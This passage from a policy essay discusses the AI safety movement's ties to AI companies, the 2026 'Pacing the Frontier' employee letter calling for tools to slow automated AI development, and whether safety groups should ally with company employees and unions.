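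AI Impacts compares safety researchers to environmentalists who promote clean fossil fuels, which would explain why the researchers often take jobs at AI companies or start their own. Even Soares, who now campaigns for a ban, co-wrote a 2022 essay calling superintelligent AI necessary for "an amazing future". AI Impacts would like to see more people who want longer lives and abundant energy but look for ways to get them without AGI. Such people might find it easier to work with unions and churches, which don't usually look forward to AGI.

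Some campaigners already treat closeness to AI companies as disqualifying. De Simone says the climate movement learned not to trust industry, and he criticises safety advocates who see some AI companies as "good guys". Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests advanced AI systems, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect something had gone wrong.

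On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies gave safety advocates a reason to reconsider how broad to be. They published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on technology and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Automated development here means using AI to do AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch. A saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

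The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The next day, the blogger Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed the letter, and said it noticeably raised his hopes that humanity would survive. Legislators who dismiss outside campaigners as alarmists will find it harder to dismiss the people who build the technology.

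The letter asked for much less than PauseAI does, though. Fortune (2026) described its aim as tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". A government could grant the request in full without the companies slowing down. The request was also easier for the companies than a promise to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no single company can risk stopping while its rivals continue, so each could sincerely want a rule that bound them all.

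A company may also want the rule because it would hold back its competitors. The programmer Simon Willison noted that, shortly before the letter, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic may be right that distillation is dangerous, but it would also profit from stopping it, so it could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

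OpenAI's record shows why a company's endorsement is not enough. Its president had helped fund Leading the Future, and two months after the letter the company joined the alliance with construction unions to promote data centres. USCAP's corporate members had similarly supported both sides. Safety groups could ask for something harder to fake, such as public support for a particular bill and an end to executives' donations to its opponents. They could work with a company on that bill without taking its money, which would also give their other partners less to object to.

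The employees may be better partners than their employers. Leading the Future had already lost a second large gift from OpenAI's president because the company's staff objected. On the Pacing the Frontier list, 267 people signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs or reputations. Safety groups know many of these people, and unions know how to protect workers who criticise their employers. Both movements could support stronger legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a provision Wiener kept in both of his California bills.
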